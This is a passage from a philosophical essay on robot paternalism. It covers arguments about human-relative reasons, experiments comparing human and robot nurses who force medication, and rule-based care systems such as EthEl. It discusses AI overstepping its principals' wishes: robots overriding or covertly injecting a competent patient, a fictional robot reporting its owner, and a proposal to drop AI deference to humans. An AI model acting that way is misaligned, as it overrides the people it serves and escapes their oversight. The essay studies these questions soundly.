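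Ho calls this reason pro tanto and denies that it licenses harassment, but it could still matter. Suppose, using invented weights, that the good an intervention would do weighs 10 and the target's autonomy weighs 11. A robot should then hold back, but a person may go ahead if the human-relative reason adds 2. If autonomy weighs 5, both may intervene, but the person has the stronger case, and Ho thinks we should prefer the person when everything else is equal. If autonomy weighs 15, neither may intervene.

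In *Don't Save Me, Let Me Die!*, a conference abstract that appears to be earlier, Ho went further and called it "morally wrong and psychologically unacceptable" for robots to interfere with our autonomy. The human-relative reason can't support such a general claim, because an agent that lacks one reason for an act may have many others.

### Tom, Rachel and the robot

Ho's main example is Tom, who is seriously ill and in great pain and has decided, after careful thought, to kill himself. In one version, robots are everywhere, and they stop him because they are faster and stronger than people. In the other, a woman called Rachel happens to pass by and stops him after failing to talk him out of it. Ho supposes that both interventions are justified, but he finds it awful for robots to force Tom to live and less awful for Rachel to do so.

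Ho's explanation rests partly on Rachel's acting out of care and partly on what happens to Tom's anger. If Tom resents Rachel, she can apologise and tell him she meant no disrespect, and he may forgive her. The robot has no will, good or ill, so Tom's resentment of it has no proper object. Ho adds that resentment can be therapeutic because it releases anger and frustration, but that Tom will not get this release once he realises that being angry with a robot is pointless.

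Ho finds the same frustration in *I, Robot*. After a car accident, the detective Del Spooner and a girl, Sarah, are both drowning, and a passing robot can save only one. Spooner keeps telling it to save Sarah. It saves him because it calculates that he has a 45 per cent chance of survival and she has 11 per cent. Spooner has distrusted robots ever since. Ho interprets his distrust as a refusal to let beings he can't meaningfully blame have a say over his life.

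The scene is weak evidence for that reading, because Spooner also objects to how the robot chose. He says that Sarah's 11 per cent chance of survival was more than enough because she was somebody's baby. He would have had the same objection to a human lifeguard who did the same sum and ignored him. The robot also may not have acted paternalistically, since it chose Spooner because he was more likely to live, not because it put his good above his wishes.

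Many people do blame machines. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that some participants blamed AI systems as much as they blamed people, while others refused to blame the systems or blamed them only moderately. Those who blamed the systems also blamed the developers more. Ho can accept this, because he asks whether such blame is fitting. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) likewise warns that finding out whether people blame machines doesn't settle whether machines are proper objects of blame. But Ho's remark about therapy is a prediction about how people will feel, and it may be false of those who are content to be angry with a machine.

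Ho says that Tom should direct his resentment at the people who deployed the robots. His anger therefore has a proper object, although those people never met him. Tom's lack of an outlet for anger also differs from the robot's lack of a reason to intervene. Lacking an outlet is bad for Tom, and a sympathetic hearing from the robots' owners might help. But if Rachel has a human-relative reason to intervene, that hearing would not give the robot the same reason.

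### Blame from a robot

Ho also uses blame to argue against the equivalence thesis. Will and his wife, Lizzy, are quarrelling in a shopping mall about whether to buy something expensive. Kate, a passer-by, tells Will to listen to his wife, and he replies that it is none of her business. On Scanlon's account of blame, he is right, because the quarrel hasn't damaged any relationship between him and Kate. But if the couple are shouting, Kate may blame them for the noise, because it is disrespectful to everyone nearby.

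Suppose a robot out shopping for its owner tells some people not to argue so loudly. Ho thinks the robot is meddling, because it isn't a person, so the noise can't disrespect it or damage any relationship it has with them. He concludes that a robot always meddles when it blames a human. This gives us a reason not to use robots to blame people, though other reasons may outweigh it.

Scanlon's account seems to support a different conclusion. Blame in his sense involves revising one's attitudes, and Ho's robot has none to revise, so it can't blame the couple at all, meddlesomely or otherwise. It can only deliver a criticism, and whether it should depends on whom it speaks for. If the mall sent it because other shoppers complained, it isn't meddling, because it is delivering the mall's criticism, much as a sign asking for quiet would.

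Ho's objection is more convincing against a robot that presents itself as wronged. If Ana's robot told her it was disappointed in her for skipping a dose, it would be claiming a place in her life that it didn't have. It could warn her about her blood sugar without making that claim.

### Objections that Ho answers

Robots may be better at some tasks, or able to do them without risking anyone's life. Ho accepts that these advantages can outweigh the human-relative reason and make a robot's intervention more justifiable than a person's. He replies that such advantages depend on the situation, just as only people who can swim have reason to jump into a pond after a child. The human-relative reason, by contrast, is generally available to people, though its strength varies with their relationships.

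This is enough to refute the equivalence thesis, but Ho doesn't say how strong the human-relative reason is, so the practical importance of the refutation is unclear. If the nurse gave the wrong dose once in every twenty injections and the robot never did, the reason would have to be very strong to justify choosing the nurse.

People also form bonds with robots, as they do with pets. Ho replies that dogs have emotions and his robots do not, and that treating a robot as a person doesn't make it one. He grants that a human-relative reason may become available to a robot when someone chooses to have a relationship with it, though he says no such choice is necessary between people. He compares the robot to an adopted child, whose family ties begin with the parent's decision. He adds that owners who approve of such a relationship are willing to let the robot interfere, so its interference is not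 paternalistic.

The comparison with adoption doesn't help Ho much. Choosing to become parents doesn't weaken adoptive parents' reasons to look after their children, and Locke held that even a natural father has authority only because he provides care. If a robot can acquire such a reason through a relationship, its lack of feeling doesn't permanently disqualify it. Accepting a relationship also doesn't mean approving everything done within it. Ana might be fond of her robot and welcome its reminders but still refuse an injection. If it injected her anyway, it would be acting without her consent.

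Another objection is that robots express the care of the people who send them. Ho agrees that goodwill can pass through a robot to some extent, but denies that this makes the robot's act equivalent to a person's. He imagines a father who leaves his daughter's upbringing to the best care robot he can buy. The robot behaves like a loving parent, yet she may reasonably feel that her father doesn't love her enough. Even if the robot is the better parent, the father should learn to do better himself unless he has a good reason why he can't.

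This argument is persuasive about fathers, because children need their parents' company as well as their help, but it is less persuasive about strangers. If nobody would otherwise have been near Tom, a town that posted a robot there hasn't withdrawn from a relationship with him. But a friend who could have come and sent a robot may well have shown less care.

Finally, someone might say that if a robot behaves exactly as if it cares, it does care. Ho finds this theory of mind controversial, but replies that if it is true, such robots are persons and his argument doesn't apply to them.

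### Whether goodwill is a reason to use force

Rachel first talks to Tom and then physically stops him. Goodwill gives her a reason to talk to him, stay with him, ask about his pain and look for a doctor who could relieve it. For Ho's argument to work, goodwill must also give her a reason to use force. If it doesn't, the human-relative reason no longer supports her once she takes hold of Tom, and her case is then no better than the robot's.

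Ho's discussion of Jane makes this difficult for him, because he would rather Charlie asked her again than pulled her up. Tom has refused more firmly than Jane did, and about something far more important to him. Ho could reply that the stakes are also higher, and that standing by while someone dies looks like indifference. That reply is plausible if Tom is confused or wavering, but Ho stipulates that Tom has thought his decision through.

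Charlie also had a reason to hold back. In the invented weights, a person's goodwill added 2 in favour of intervening. If the same relationship also added 2 against it, the person and the robot would have equally strong cases for overriding Tom. If it added 3 against, the robot's case would be stronger, which is the reverse of what Ho wants to show.

### People who do not care

It is also unclear whether Rachel has the human-relative reason because she cares about Tom or because she is the sort of being who could. Suppose that Victor passes by instead. He judges that Tom would be better off alive and stops him, but he feels nothing for him.

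Ho seems committed to saying that Victor has the reason, since Charlie had it without feeling concern for Jane. Yet he says Rachel differs from the robot because she acts out of care. He also says that a disloyal husband who no longer loves his wife may have a weaker reason to intervene in her life than her loyal friend has. He could combine these claims by holding that anyone capable of reactive attitudes has some human-relative reason, and that real care strengthens it. Victor would then have only a slightly better claim than the robot.

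A human who had never been capable of reactive attitudes would apparently lack the reason altogether. Ho allows for this by limiting the reason to humans "capable of moral agency", if that phrase means more than good behaviour. In that case, the reason comes from taking part in certain relationships, and the visitor Iru might acquire it by learning to take part in them.

Reactive attitudes are not always a good guide to what people owe one another, either. *Who is responsible?* (2025) reports the philosopher Kate Manne's criticism that these attitudes often follow imbalances of power and police how vulnerable groups behave. A man may be sincerely distressed when his wife drinks in public and not at all distressed when his brother does. Ho would say that the man's distress gives him a reason only if it is appropriate. But if a standard of appropriateness determines which attitudes give reasons,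 we need to explain why a robot that applied the standard correctly would still lack those reasons.

### Whether a robot insults less

Quong and Shiffrin object to what paternalists think of their targets. These objections don't apply to the robot because, on Ho's stipulations, it has no opinion of Tom. If a safety net under a bridge had caught him instead, he might be furious to be alive, but he wouldn't think the net looked down on him. Rachel, by contrast, listened to his reasons and overruled them.

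Tom's resentment of the robot has no object because the robot shows him neither contempt nor indifference. Ho regards this as a loss to Tom, but it also means the robot hasn't insulted him. Tom may prefer the robot if he hates people's pity, or Rachel if he would most value an apology. Ho's claim that robot paternalism would be less acceptable from Tom's point of view therefore depends partly on what Tom is like.

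The people who deployed the robot may still have insulted Tom. If they programmed it to stop everyone who tries to jump, they have the same defence as a legislator who makes a general rule. They lose that defence if the robot questions Tom and classifies him as a poor judge of his own life.

Tom can still complain that the decision was his. On Groll's account, Rachel and the robot both fail to let his will settle the matter. A robot may therefore do better than Rachel if paternalism is wrong because of the intervener's attitude, but not if it is wrong because the intervener takes over someone else's decision.

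### Robots that follow the rules

Ho excludes his robots from ordinary interpersonal relationships because they lack reactive attitudes. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) also draws on Strawson but sets a lower requirement for joining the moral community. Gogoshin asks what we respond to when we praise or blame someone. We can't observe other people's motives, and we rarely ask why someone did the right thing. When we ask wrongdoers for their reasons, they often rationalise what they did.

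Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to see the end of a match. His friend's resentment stings, which gives him a reason to keep his promises in future, but not the reason he ignored, which was that he had promised. Gogoshin concludes that blame directly shapes only behaviour, and that our practices require people to follow moral rules reliably, whatever their motives. If following moral rules reliably is enough to make someone a responsible agent, and responsible agents belong to the moral community, then a robot that does so belongs to it too.

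Gogoshin assumes that engineers could build such a robot and leaves open whether we should welcome it as a member. Anyone who dislikes the conclusion can add a requirement, such as sentience. Gogoshin also distinguishes responsible agency from moral autonomy (acting for moral reasons themselves) and doesn't think the robots would have moral autonomy, though many people may not have much of it either.

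The robots could not feel guilty or be forgiven, so blaming them would leave what Gogoshin calls a "blame vacuum." Gogoshin replies that we already face this problem with some people, such as those struggling with addiction or mental disorder, who can't always respond as the people they have wronged want them to. Institutions could take responsibility and offer redress on behalf of such people, and could do the same for robots.

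Tom would then have somewhere to take his complaint. A robot that learned from people's reactions might also become less likely to seize the next person in his position, so his anger could be useful even if it had no proper target. The Gradient's "machine guilt" is meant to correct a robot's errors in a similar way. But a robot trained by anger might learn to avoid making people angry rather than to avoid wrongdoing. It could do this by intervening only when nobody would notice, for example by injecting Ana while she slept.

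Gogoshin considers robots as possible targets of blame, not as agents that blame people or override their decisions. Membership would not give robots Ho's additional reason, since they could qualify without having reactive attitudes. It also wouldn't entitle a robot to inject Ana, just as it doesn't entitle the nurse to. If there is a moral rule against forcing treatment on competent adults, a robot that reliably followed moral rules would not inject her.

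In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) also argues that we could hold artificial systems responsible in some ways. Gogoshin explains that Tigard adopts a view on which responsibility has several forms. Attributability concerns an agent's character, accountability its regard for others, and answerability its judgements about reasons. A robot that could explain why it ranked Ana's health above her refusal might be answerable in this sense even if it had no regard for her. The explanation would not satisfy Ana if the robot could not treat her complaint as a reason to change its judgement.

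In a companion paper, *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), Tigard accepts that AI systems are too unlike people to bear the same sorts of responsibility. But he thinks responsibility is found mainly in the practices and relationships of human communities, and that these communities now contain artificial agents. He and Ho both deny that robots take part in moral life as people do, but Tigard's view allows for kinds of partial participation, which helps in thinking about a robot that can answer some of Ana's complaints but not others.

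### Klara and Adam

Ho stipulates that his robots have no emotions and are not persons, as though the two went together. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022), in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, deny that a person must be able to feel. By "moral standing" they mean moral status, not standing to intervene. They draw on ubuntu, a body of African thought whose name is often translated as "humanness". They hold that individuals gradually become persons by joining in a community's life and treating its members well. A human being can fail to become a person in this sense, though others still owe him moral concern.

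Jecker and colleagues compare robots from two novels. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, Klara is the devoted companion of a sick girl, Josie, and grows close to Josie's mother. In Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, Adam is sentient, brilliant and morally strict. He discovers that one of his owners, Miranda, lied in court to convict the man who had raped her closest friend. He reports her, and she goes to prison. He also gives away the money he has earned for her and her partner, Charlie, and their plan to adopt a boy fails. Jecker and colleagues count Klara as a person whether or not she can feel, but they don't count Adam as one because he can't form close ties with the people around him.

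If Jecker and colleagues are right, an emotionless robot might still be a person, and Ho would have to show that it lacked the human-relative reason without relying on his stipulation. Ho also contrasts people, who have relationships by default, with robots, which have them only by someone's choice. That contrast would be less sharp, because humans too have to grow into personhood. Ho could reply that Klara only behaves as if she were kind, but Jecker and colleagues think that how she relates to people matters more than what she feels.

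They still don't treat humans and robots as equals. Other things being equal, they would want someone who could save only Josie or Klara to save Josie, even if Klara were improved so that she related to people better than any human could. In *Two Steps Forward* (2022), a reply to the philosopher John-Stewart Gordon, they explain that being human connects us to other humans in morally significant ways, and that aliens with no such connection might reasonably choose differently. This resembles Ho's human-relative reason, but it concerns whom to help, not who may interfere. They also want human communities to have the final say over a robot's moral status and to be able to deactivate a robot that becomes dangerous.

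Other writers have used ubuntu to argue against humanoid robots. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises one argument that robots should not replace human relationships, because people become more human by depending on one another. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, find shortcomings both in accounts that base a robot's moral status on its inner properties and in accounts that base it on relationships.

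The disagreement about Adam is more relevant to who may intervene. Gordon thinks Adam was right to report Miranda, because lying is wrong. Jecker and colleagues object that he intentionally brought his family to despair without giving them a chance to deliberate with him. Adam was probably not acting paternalistically, since he seems to have wanted justice rather than Miranda's good. But Ho points out that preventing people from doing wrong would be a form of paternalism if acting morally were part of living well.

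The objection to Adam applies equally to a robot that injects Ana in her sleep, since she gets no chance to discuss the injection first. If the robot had lived with her for years and she had grown fond of it, Jecker and colleagues could count that relationship towards its personhood, but treating her as Adam treated his family would count against its personhood.

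## Experiments on human and robot carers who override patients

Ho predicts that people will find paternalism less acceptable from a robot than from a person. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, psychologists in Finland, tested something close to this. In four main experiments, they asked people to judge a human or robot nurse who either forced medicine on an unwilling patient or left the patient alone. Participants judged the robot more harshly than the human for using force, but usually judged the two similarly for leaving the patient alone.

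### Interviews in care homes

An anthropologist interviewed 30 people aged 69 to 97 in nine Finnish residential homes. The anthropologist read each of them a story in which a robot nurse medicates a patient by force, then asked how they would feel if the nurse had been human.

Most residents reacted with aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost control. Many focused so much on this loss that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Residents who still managed most of their own daily lives felt most threatened. A few of those who needed the most care supposed they would get used to anything.

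They disagreed about whether a human nurse would be better. Some thought she would be worse because she would be deliberately violating the patient's wishes. But many said a patient could at least ask a human nurse for her reasons or appeal to her empathy. A woman of 73 said a human nurse could go back to the doctor and find out what the order meant. A man of 85 trusted a person more than a robot because a person was "a mammal like me."

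Two thirds of the residents held the doctor or the robot's programmer responsible for the forced medication. When they imagined a human nurse, about half held the nurse responsible. Many were unsure who should be held responsible for the robot's act, but they were adamant that the robot could not be.

These worries are closer to the answerability requirement than to Ho's human-relative reason. A machine that felt nothing might still relieve some of them if it explained the order accurately and passed the patient's complaint to the doctor. The interviews couldn't test this. Every resident also heard the robot story first, so the interviews couldn't show how residents would have reacted to a human nurse alone.

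### Lena and Lena-X

The experiments used a similar story, set in 2035. The nurse is either Lena, an experienced hospital nurse, or Lena-X, an advanced nursing robot. A patient in involuntary treatment refuses medicine, and the chief physician insists that the patient take it. The nurse knows, Lena from experience and Lena-X from its database, that the medicine is not absolutely necessary. The nurse then either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the physician and respects the refusal.

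Each participant read one version and rated ten statements, including that the nurse's actions were morally right, inhumane or in the patient's best interests. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more approval of the nurse's conduct.

The first experiment, which the researchers call Study 2, involved 135 visitors to a public library. The robot nurse that forced the medication scored 0.97 points lower than the human nurse who did the same. The human and robot nurses scored about equally when they respected the refusal.

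This experiment was small, and its result depended partly on the choice of questions. In a master's thesis, *Do Cute Nursing Robots Get a Free Pass?*, Lukin (2020) analysed what appear to be the same 135 people's answers on a 16-item scale, which also asked whether the nurse was trustworthy or should be fired. On that scale, the evidence that the robot's disadvantage depended on the use of force fell short of statistical significance. Lukin also showed 214 other people robots with more or less cute faces and found that the face had no direct effect on their moral judgements. The case for a difference between human and robot nurses therefore rests mainly on the later, larger experiments.

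### What competence did and did not change

People might object to a robot using force because they expect it to be bad at its job. To test this, Laakasuo and colleagues added a description of the nurse's work to the story in Study 3. They recruited 1,200 people online and analysed the answers of the 981 who met their requirements for attention, comprehension and fluency in English. The competent nurse worked very precisely and was praised by her colleagues. The incompetent one kept making mistakes, and her colleagues doubted that she could do the job. The robot versions had matching descriptions.

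The robot that used force scored 0.58 points below the human when both were described as competent, and 0.68 below when both were described as incompetent. If doubts about skill had been the main objection to the robot, describing both nurses as equally skilled should have removed most of the gap. Participants did notice the descriptions, since they generally scored competent nurses higher.

This counts against the view that ordinary objections to robots are really objections to inaccuracy. But the descriptions presented the nurse as precise in carrying out tasks, without mentioning how well she could tell when force was warranted, which would have been closer to moral competence. Comparing equally skilled nurses also doesn't show how much extra skill would make up for being a robot.

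Participants preferred that a competent human nurse respect the patient's refusal, but they rated an incompetent one 0.35 points higher if she obeyed the doctor and used force. Perhaps they did not trust her belief that the patient could manage without the medicine. They did not make the same exception for an incompetent robot.

Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that character matters when people judge human decisions but not when they judge a robot's. That is too strong for Study 3, in which competent robots also scored better than incompetent ones and the overall effect of competence was not significantly larger for humans. A related experiment with 403 people, recruited through Finnish student unions, varied how well colleagues liked the nurse. Popularity affected only the judgements of the human. However, the unpopular human was sometimes late and disliked working overtime, while the unpopular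 robot had batteries that constantly needed recharging, so the experiment did not really vary the robot's character.

### The patient's death and the doctor's orders

In Study 4, with 268 library visitors, the story continued to the next day. The patient's condition either stayed the same or the patient died of a sudden illness, and nothing in the story connected the death to the nurse's decision. Participants still judged the nurse more harshly when the patient died, whatever the nurse had done. The robot that used force scored lower than the human whether the patient lived (by 0.56 points) or died (by 0.70 points).

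*Can robots have morals?*, a University of Helsinki press release about the research, reports that people also held the human more responsible than the robot for the patient's fate. It adds that people "accepted" forced medication by a human nurse, but the experiments showed only that participants disapproved less of the human than of the robot, not that they thought she was entitled to use force.

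Study 5 tested whether people minded the absence of a human in charge. For half of its 500 online participants, the doctor who gave the order was an AI. The robot nurse again scored lower than the human nurse when it used force, whichever doctor it obeyed. The researchers report a difference of 1.44 points, but this appears to be the sum of the gaps under the two doctors, which would make the average gap about 0.72, in line with the earlier experiments. Participants did not condemn the robot more when the doctor was also an AI. They approved most when a robot nurse disobeyed an AI doctor and left the patient alone.

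The design makes these results harder to interpret because a nurse could respect the patient's refusal only by disobeying the doctor. If participants disliked robots in general but admired a robot that questioned its orders, the two attitudes could cancel out when the robot respected the refusal. Participants would then judge robot and human nurses differently only when the nurses used force. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that people may tolerate disobedience more from a robot than from a human.

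The orders also mean that the nurse did not start the intervention. Participants may have thought that the doctor was overriding the patient, and that the nurse was at fault for going along with it. Their judgements might be different if Lena-X itself had decided on the treatment.

The medicine was not strictly necessary, so the case for using force was weak. If the patient had needed the drug to survive, the gap between human and robot might have been narrower or wider. The patient was in involuntary treatment, but the story does not specify whether the patient had decision-making capacity, so some participants may have imagined someone like Ana and others someone too confused to refuse.

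The wording also differed slightly, in that Lena "decides" to use force but Lena-X "calculates" that it is better to do so. The robot that respected the refusal also calculated, and participants didn't mark it down for this. Still, calculation may sound much more callous when it leads to someone holding a patient down.

### Insisting without force

An online experiment with a gentler story found no gap. The participants were 524 adults, most of them from Brazil or Portugal. In the story, Lena was a human or robot nurse caring for a woman at home who had a physical illness but no cognitive problems. The woman refused her medicine because it was unpleasant, and Lena explained either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. Lena then either respected the refusal or told the patient that she did not accept it and that the patient would have to take the medicine. The story ended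 there, without Lena using force.

On a seven-point scale of moral acceptability, participants gave Lena an average of 5.16 when she respected the refusal and 4.54 when she did not. Whether she was a human or a robot made no significant difference, and the robot that insisted also averaged 4.54.

This is a clear test of paternalism towards a competent adult, and its result on the main question, acceptability, goes against Ho's prediction. That may be because people mind a robot's physical force more than its insistence. But the experiments also differed in the patient's condition, the setting and the participants' nationality, and no doctor directly ordered Lena to force the patient. Even the human Lena followed instructions from an AI system, which may have made her seem more like the robot.

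The participants did rate the human and the robot differently in other ways. They gave the human 4.44 for moral responsibility and the robot 3.30, and they found the human slightly warmer. Both seemed much warmer when they respected the refusal, but also a little less competent and trustworthy. People can therefore disapprove of an intervention and still think it shows competence, so a carer's reputation for competence is a poor guide to whether people think she may override a patient.

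In another survey, 223 Americans judged what a care robot may do when a woman called Annie refuses a medicine that would prevent one of eight conditions, ranging from mild to severe. Respondents widely agreed that the robot could repeat its request and that it should never physically restrain her. For the most severe conditions, they also accepted that it could record her decision and inform her doctor or someone she trusted. They agreed much less about whether it could restrict her freedom in other ways when she risked severe depression or acute schizophrenia. The survey had no human carer for comparison, so it can't show whether respondents would have allowed a nurse to do more.

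### Whether a machine should be the one to decide

Someone can think a decision was right and still object to who made it. Laakasuo and colleagues asked people to judge what the nurse did. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked whether the agent should have been making the decision, which is closer to the question of standing.

One experiment used a medical case in which a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. Surgery could repair his spine but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents in time. Depending on the version, Dr Jones or a computer called HealthComp decides to operate, and Jason dies. On a five-point scale of permissibility, participants gave the doctor 2.81 and the computer 1.91. In other experiments, people preferred a human to decide even when the outcome was good.

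Bigman and Gray attribute part of this aversion to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. Participants thought HealthComp was less able than the doctor to think and plan, and hardly able to feel anything. Once the researchers took these ratings into account, the gap in permissibility was no longer significant. The story had described HealthComp as totally lacking in compassion, but people were also averse to a machine making parole decisions when the description did not mention compassion.

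But the ratings of mind don't establish what caused the disapproval. Participants rated HealthComp's mind after they had judged whether it should decide, so people who disliked its role may have rated its mind lower as a result. Bigman and Gray also tried making a machine seem more capable of feeling, but this didn't reduce the aversion. Making it seem more expert reduced the aversion only when its advantage over humans was especially obvious. Limiting the machine to giving advice also reduced it.

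Other findings conflict on whether people accept a machine's decisions more when it seems to have a mind. Laakasuo and colleagues read Bigman and Gray's results as suggesting that a medical computer became less acceptable as a decision-maker when it seemed to have more of a mind. But they also cite a 2019 study in which Young and Monroe found that people tolerated a machine's moral decisions more when it seemed to have human-like mental capacities, though still less than they tolerated a human's. Laakasuo and colleagues did not vary how much of a mind the robot nurse seemed to have, so their experiments can't resolve this conflict.

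The care-home residents' views suggest why the findings might conflict. Some wanted a nurse who could feel for the patient, and others were more disturbed by a nurse who knew exactly what she was doing. A machine that seems to have more of a mind may seem both more caring and more guilty. The stronger impression could depend on whether the machine is helping someone or holding her down.

More recent work suggests that the machine's task matters too. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 people considered an AI either making moral decisions or checking that others complied with moral standards. Their preference for AI averaged 34.47 for making decisions and 46.89 for checking compliance. Participants often said that moral decisions need a human because they are emotional and complex, but that an AI might enforce standards more reliably because it has no ulterior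 motives. By this reasoning, people might welcome a robot that stopped a nurse from injecting Ana without her consent, but object to one that decided to inject her.

People are also reluctant to rely on machines when nobody is being overridden. Participants in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) gave an average rating of 2.98 to relying on AI for medical advice without a health professional, compared with 3.72 for a robot lecturing in place of a teacher. A patient who follows a chatbot's advice has chosen to do so. If people disapprove even of that, some of the disapproval of Lena-X may have little to do with paternalism.

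### Whose robot it is

A care robot usually belongs to someone, and people seem to think this affects what it may refuse to do. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports on a poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, that received 325 responses. In one case, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who is too frail to fetch things for herself, orders her care robot to bring her a drink, although her doctor has told her to stop drinking. In the other, Jack, who is severely obese and has had a stroke, asks his robot for junk food.

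More than three quarters of respondents said that the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, compared with fewer than half if someone else did. Almost half of those who thought that Emma's or Jack's own robot should always obey thought that somebody else's robot never should. But when asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

The robot's skill and feelings are the same whoever owns it, so neither can explain the shift. Respondents may have seen a patient's own robot as a tool for carrying out her wishes and a hospital's robot as a member of staff. One respondent wrote that people should be able to do whatever they want with their property. Another suggested that the patient and the doctor program the robot together, which would base its standing to refuse on the patient's permission.

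The poll provides only weak support for making standing depend on ownership. Some respondents whose answers changed with the robot's owner did not endorse the principle when they saw it stated. Refusing to fetch a drink is also much milder than forcing medicine on someone, and buying a robot doesn't give a hospital the right to control Emma's life. Still, she can't get her own drink, so a robot that refuses effectively decides for her.

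### From judgements to standing

Participants' scores don't directly measure standing. In Study 4, people thought worse of the nurse because the patient later died of an unrelated illness. If Lena was entitled to act in the evening, the patient's death the next day could not change that. Prejudice could also produce a gap in scores. If patients rated forced medication 0.7 points lower when the nurse was an immigrant, that would not show that immigrants have less standing to treat patients. The gap between Lena and Lena-X therefore counts against the robot only if something other than the scores justifies it.

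People's attitudes can still affect whether an intervention is justified. In the accuracy test, a robot that was right 95 per cent of the time passed because its expected gain of 25 units exceeded the 20 that Ana lost by being overridden. If being overridden by a machine frightened her more and raised her loss to 30, the robot would fail. The interviews suggest that some people do feel this fear. But the experimental participants were judging a stranger's treatment, so their scores don't measure how much worse a patient would feel.

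Raz holds that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to the people under it. On his view, widespread distrust of robots could matter if it arose because people couldn't find out whether the robots were reliable, but it would matter less if it persisted despite good evidence that they were.

Surveys might also help a carer guess what an unconscious stranger would have wanted if she has no family to ask and left no record of her wishes. They are of little use with Ana, who is awake and may not share the average participant's opinion. She might prefer Lena-X because it wouldn't pity her, or she might refuse both nurses.

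The human nurse's higher score also does not show that she had standing. In most of the experiments, participants rated forcing the medication lower overall than respecting the refusal. They could consistently believe that neither nurse was entitled to use force and that it was worse when the robot did.

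## How artificial agents decide to intervene, and who answers for them

Lena-X is fictional, but researchers have been programming machines to respond when patients refuse medicine since the 2000s. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson designed EthEl, a system that reminds an elderly patient to take medicine and decides when to report a refusal to an overseer such as a nurse. EthEl is now mainly of historical interest, but the Andersons published its rule, so anyone can work out what it would do in Ana's case.

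### EthEl's rule

EthEl has three duties: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each possible action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The Andersons borrowed the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of several duties that can override one another. Ross left conflicts between duties to people's judgement, but a machine needs a more definite rule, so the Andersons had a program learn one from examples.

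*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* explains that the scores allowed 18 possible cases, and that the program learned from four on which medical ethicists agreed. The resulting rule was that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either do any harm or sacrifice a large benefit. For EthEl, challenging a refusal means telling the overseer.

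The scores change with time. In an example from the same paper, a patient, Edith, is an hour late with her medicine but not yet in danger. A reminder scores 0 for avoiding harm, 0 for doing good and −1 for autonomy, while saying nothing scores 0, 0 and 2. Some hours later a reminder could prevent serious harm, so it scores 2, 2 and −1, and EthEl reminds her. The paper adds up each set of scores, but the learned rule compares the actions on one duty at a time.

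Ana's refusal is fully autonomous, so under this rule EthEl would accept it and tell nobody, however ill she would become. Two days later, when untreated diabetes has confused her, her refusal would no longer be autonomous and EthEl would call the nurse. The rule serves her fairly well if somebody correctly judges whether she still has capacity, which is often the hardest part.

The Andersons later produced a different rule. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, score harm and autonomy from −1 to +1 and benefit from −2 to +2. Their robot should notify the overseer if any of these conditions holds:

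- Notifying scores at least 1 point higher than silence on avoiding harm.
- Notifying scores at least 3 points higher on benefit.
- Notifying scores no more than 1 point lower on harm, 3 points lower on benefit and 1 point lower on autonomy.

If Ana refuses insulin, notifying the nurse scores +1 on harm and −1 on autonomy, and silence scores the reverse. Notifying is 2 points better on harm, which satisfies the first condition, so the robot reports her regardless of her autonomy. If the medicine would only make her more comfortable, notifying might be 2 points better on benefit and 2 points worse on autonomy, and the robot would keep quiet. Taken literally, the last condition has the robot notify even when that is slightly worse on every duty, which shows that a rule can fit all the cases it was learned from and still give odd answers in others.

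The two rules lead to opposite conclusions about Ana, but neither would let the robot inject her. It can at most tell someone who is already treating her. That still takes a decision away from her, since she may not want the nurse to know yet, but the nurse can then come and talk to her.

The Andersons base their rules on agreement among ethicists, and would keep such machines out of any area where they don't agree. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that ethicists' intuitions may be no more reliable than anyone else's. They also object to giving autonomy a score. Suppose a company has an innocent manager jailed to please the media, and 10,000 shareholders gain one point each. To forbid this, the designers would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, although −2 would be enough if there were one shareholder. This objection assumes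 that benefits can be traded against autonomy, but the first rule doesn't allow that while a refusal is fully autonomous. Still, it shows how hard it is to score Ana's refusal, since the score shouldn't depend on how much good the insulin would do.

Ethicists also don't gain a say over Ana's treatment by agreeing with each other. Hooker and Kim argue that interfering with someone doesn't violate her autonomy if she has given informed consent to it, which is a better basis for reporting Ana's refusals. When it installs the robot, a hospital could ask Ana which refusals she is willing to have reported.

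*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, by contrast, suggests that a mature artificial agent may eventually have only one duty, to bring about enough expected welfare. It rejects a duty to always defer to humans because human judgement is so often biased. Such an agent would give weight to Ana's refusal only to the extent that overriding it made her or others unhappy.

Much also depends on whether Ana can stop the robot. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, distinguishes robots that wait for a human to choose, robots that act unless a human stops them, and robots that no human can direct. The second kind can treat silence as permission. For example, Ana's robot might announce at midnight, while she is asleep, that it will inject her unless she objects.

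### When disobeying serves a person better

EthEl works from scores that people supply. A robot could instead try to learn what Ana wants from the orders she gives. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a mathematical model of this. A person gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot either follows it or does something else. Both are trying to satisfy the person's preferences, but only she knows what these are, and she sometimes orders the wrong thing. The chance that she orders action *a* is proportional to

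exp(*Q*(*a*) / *β*)

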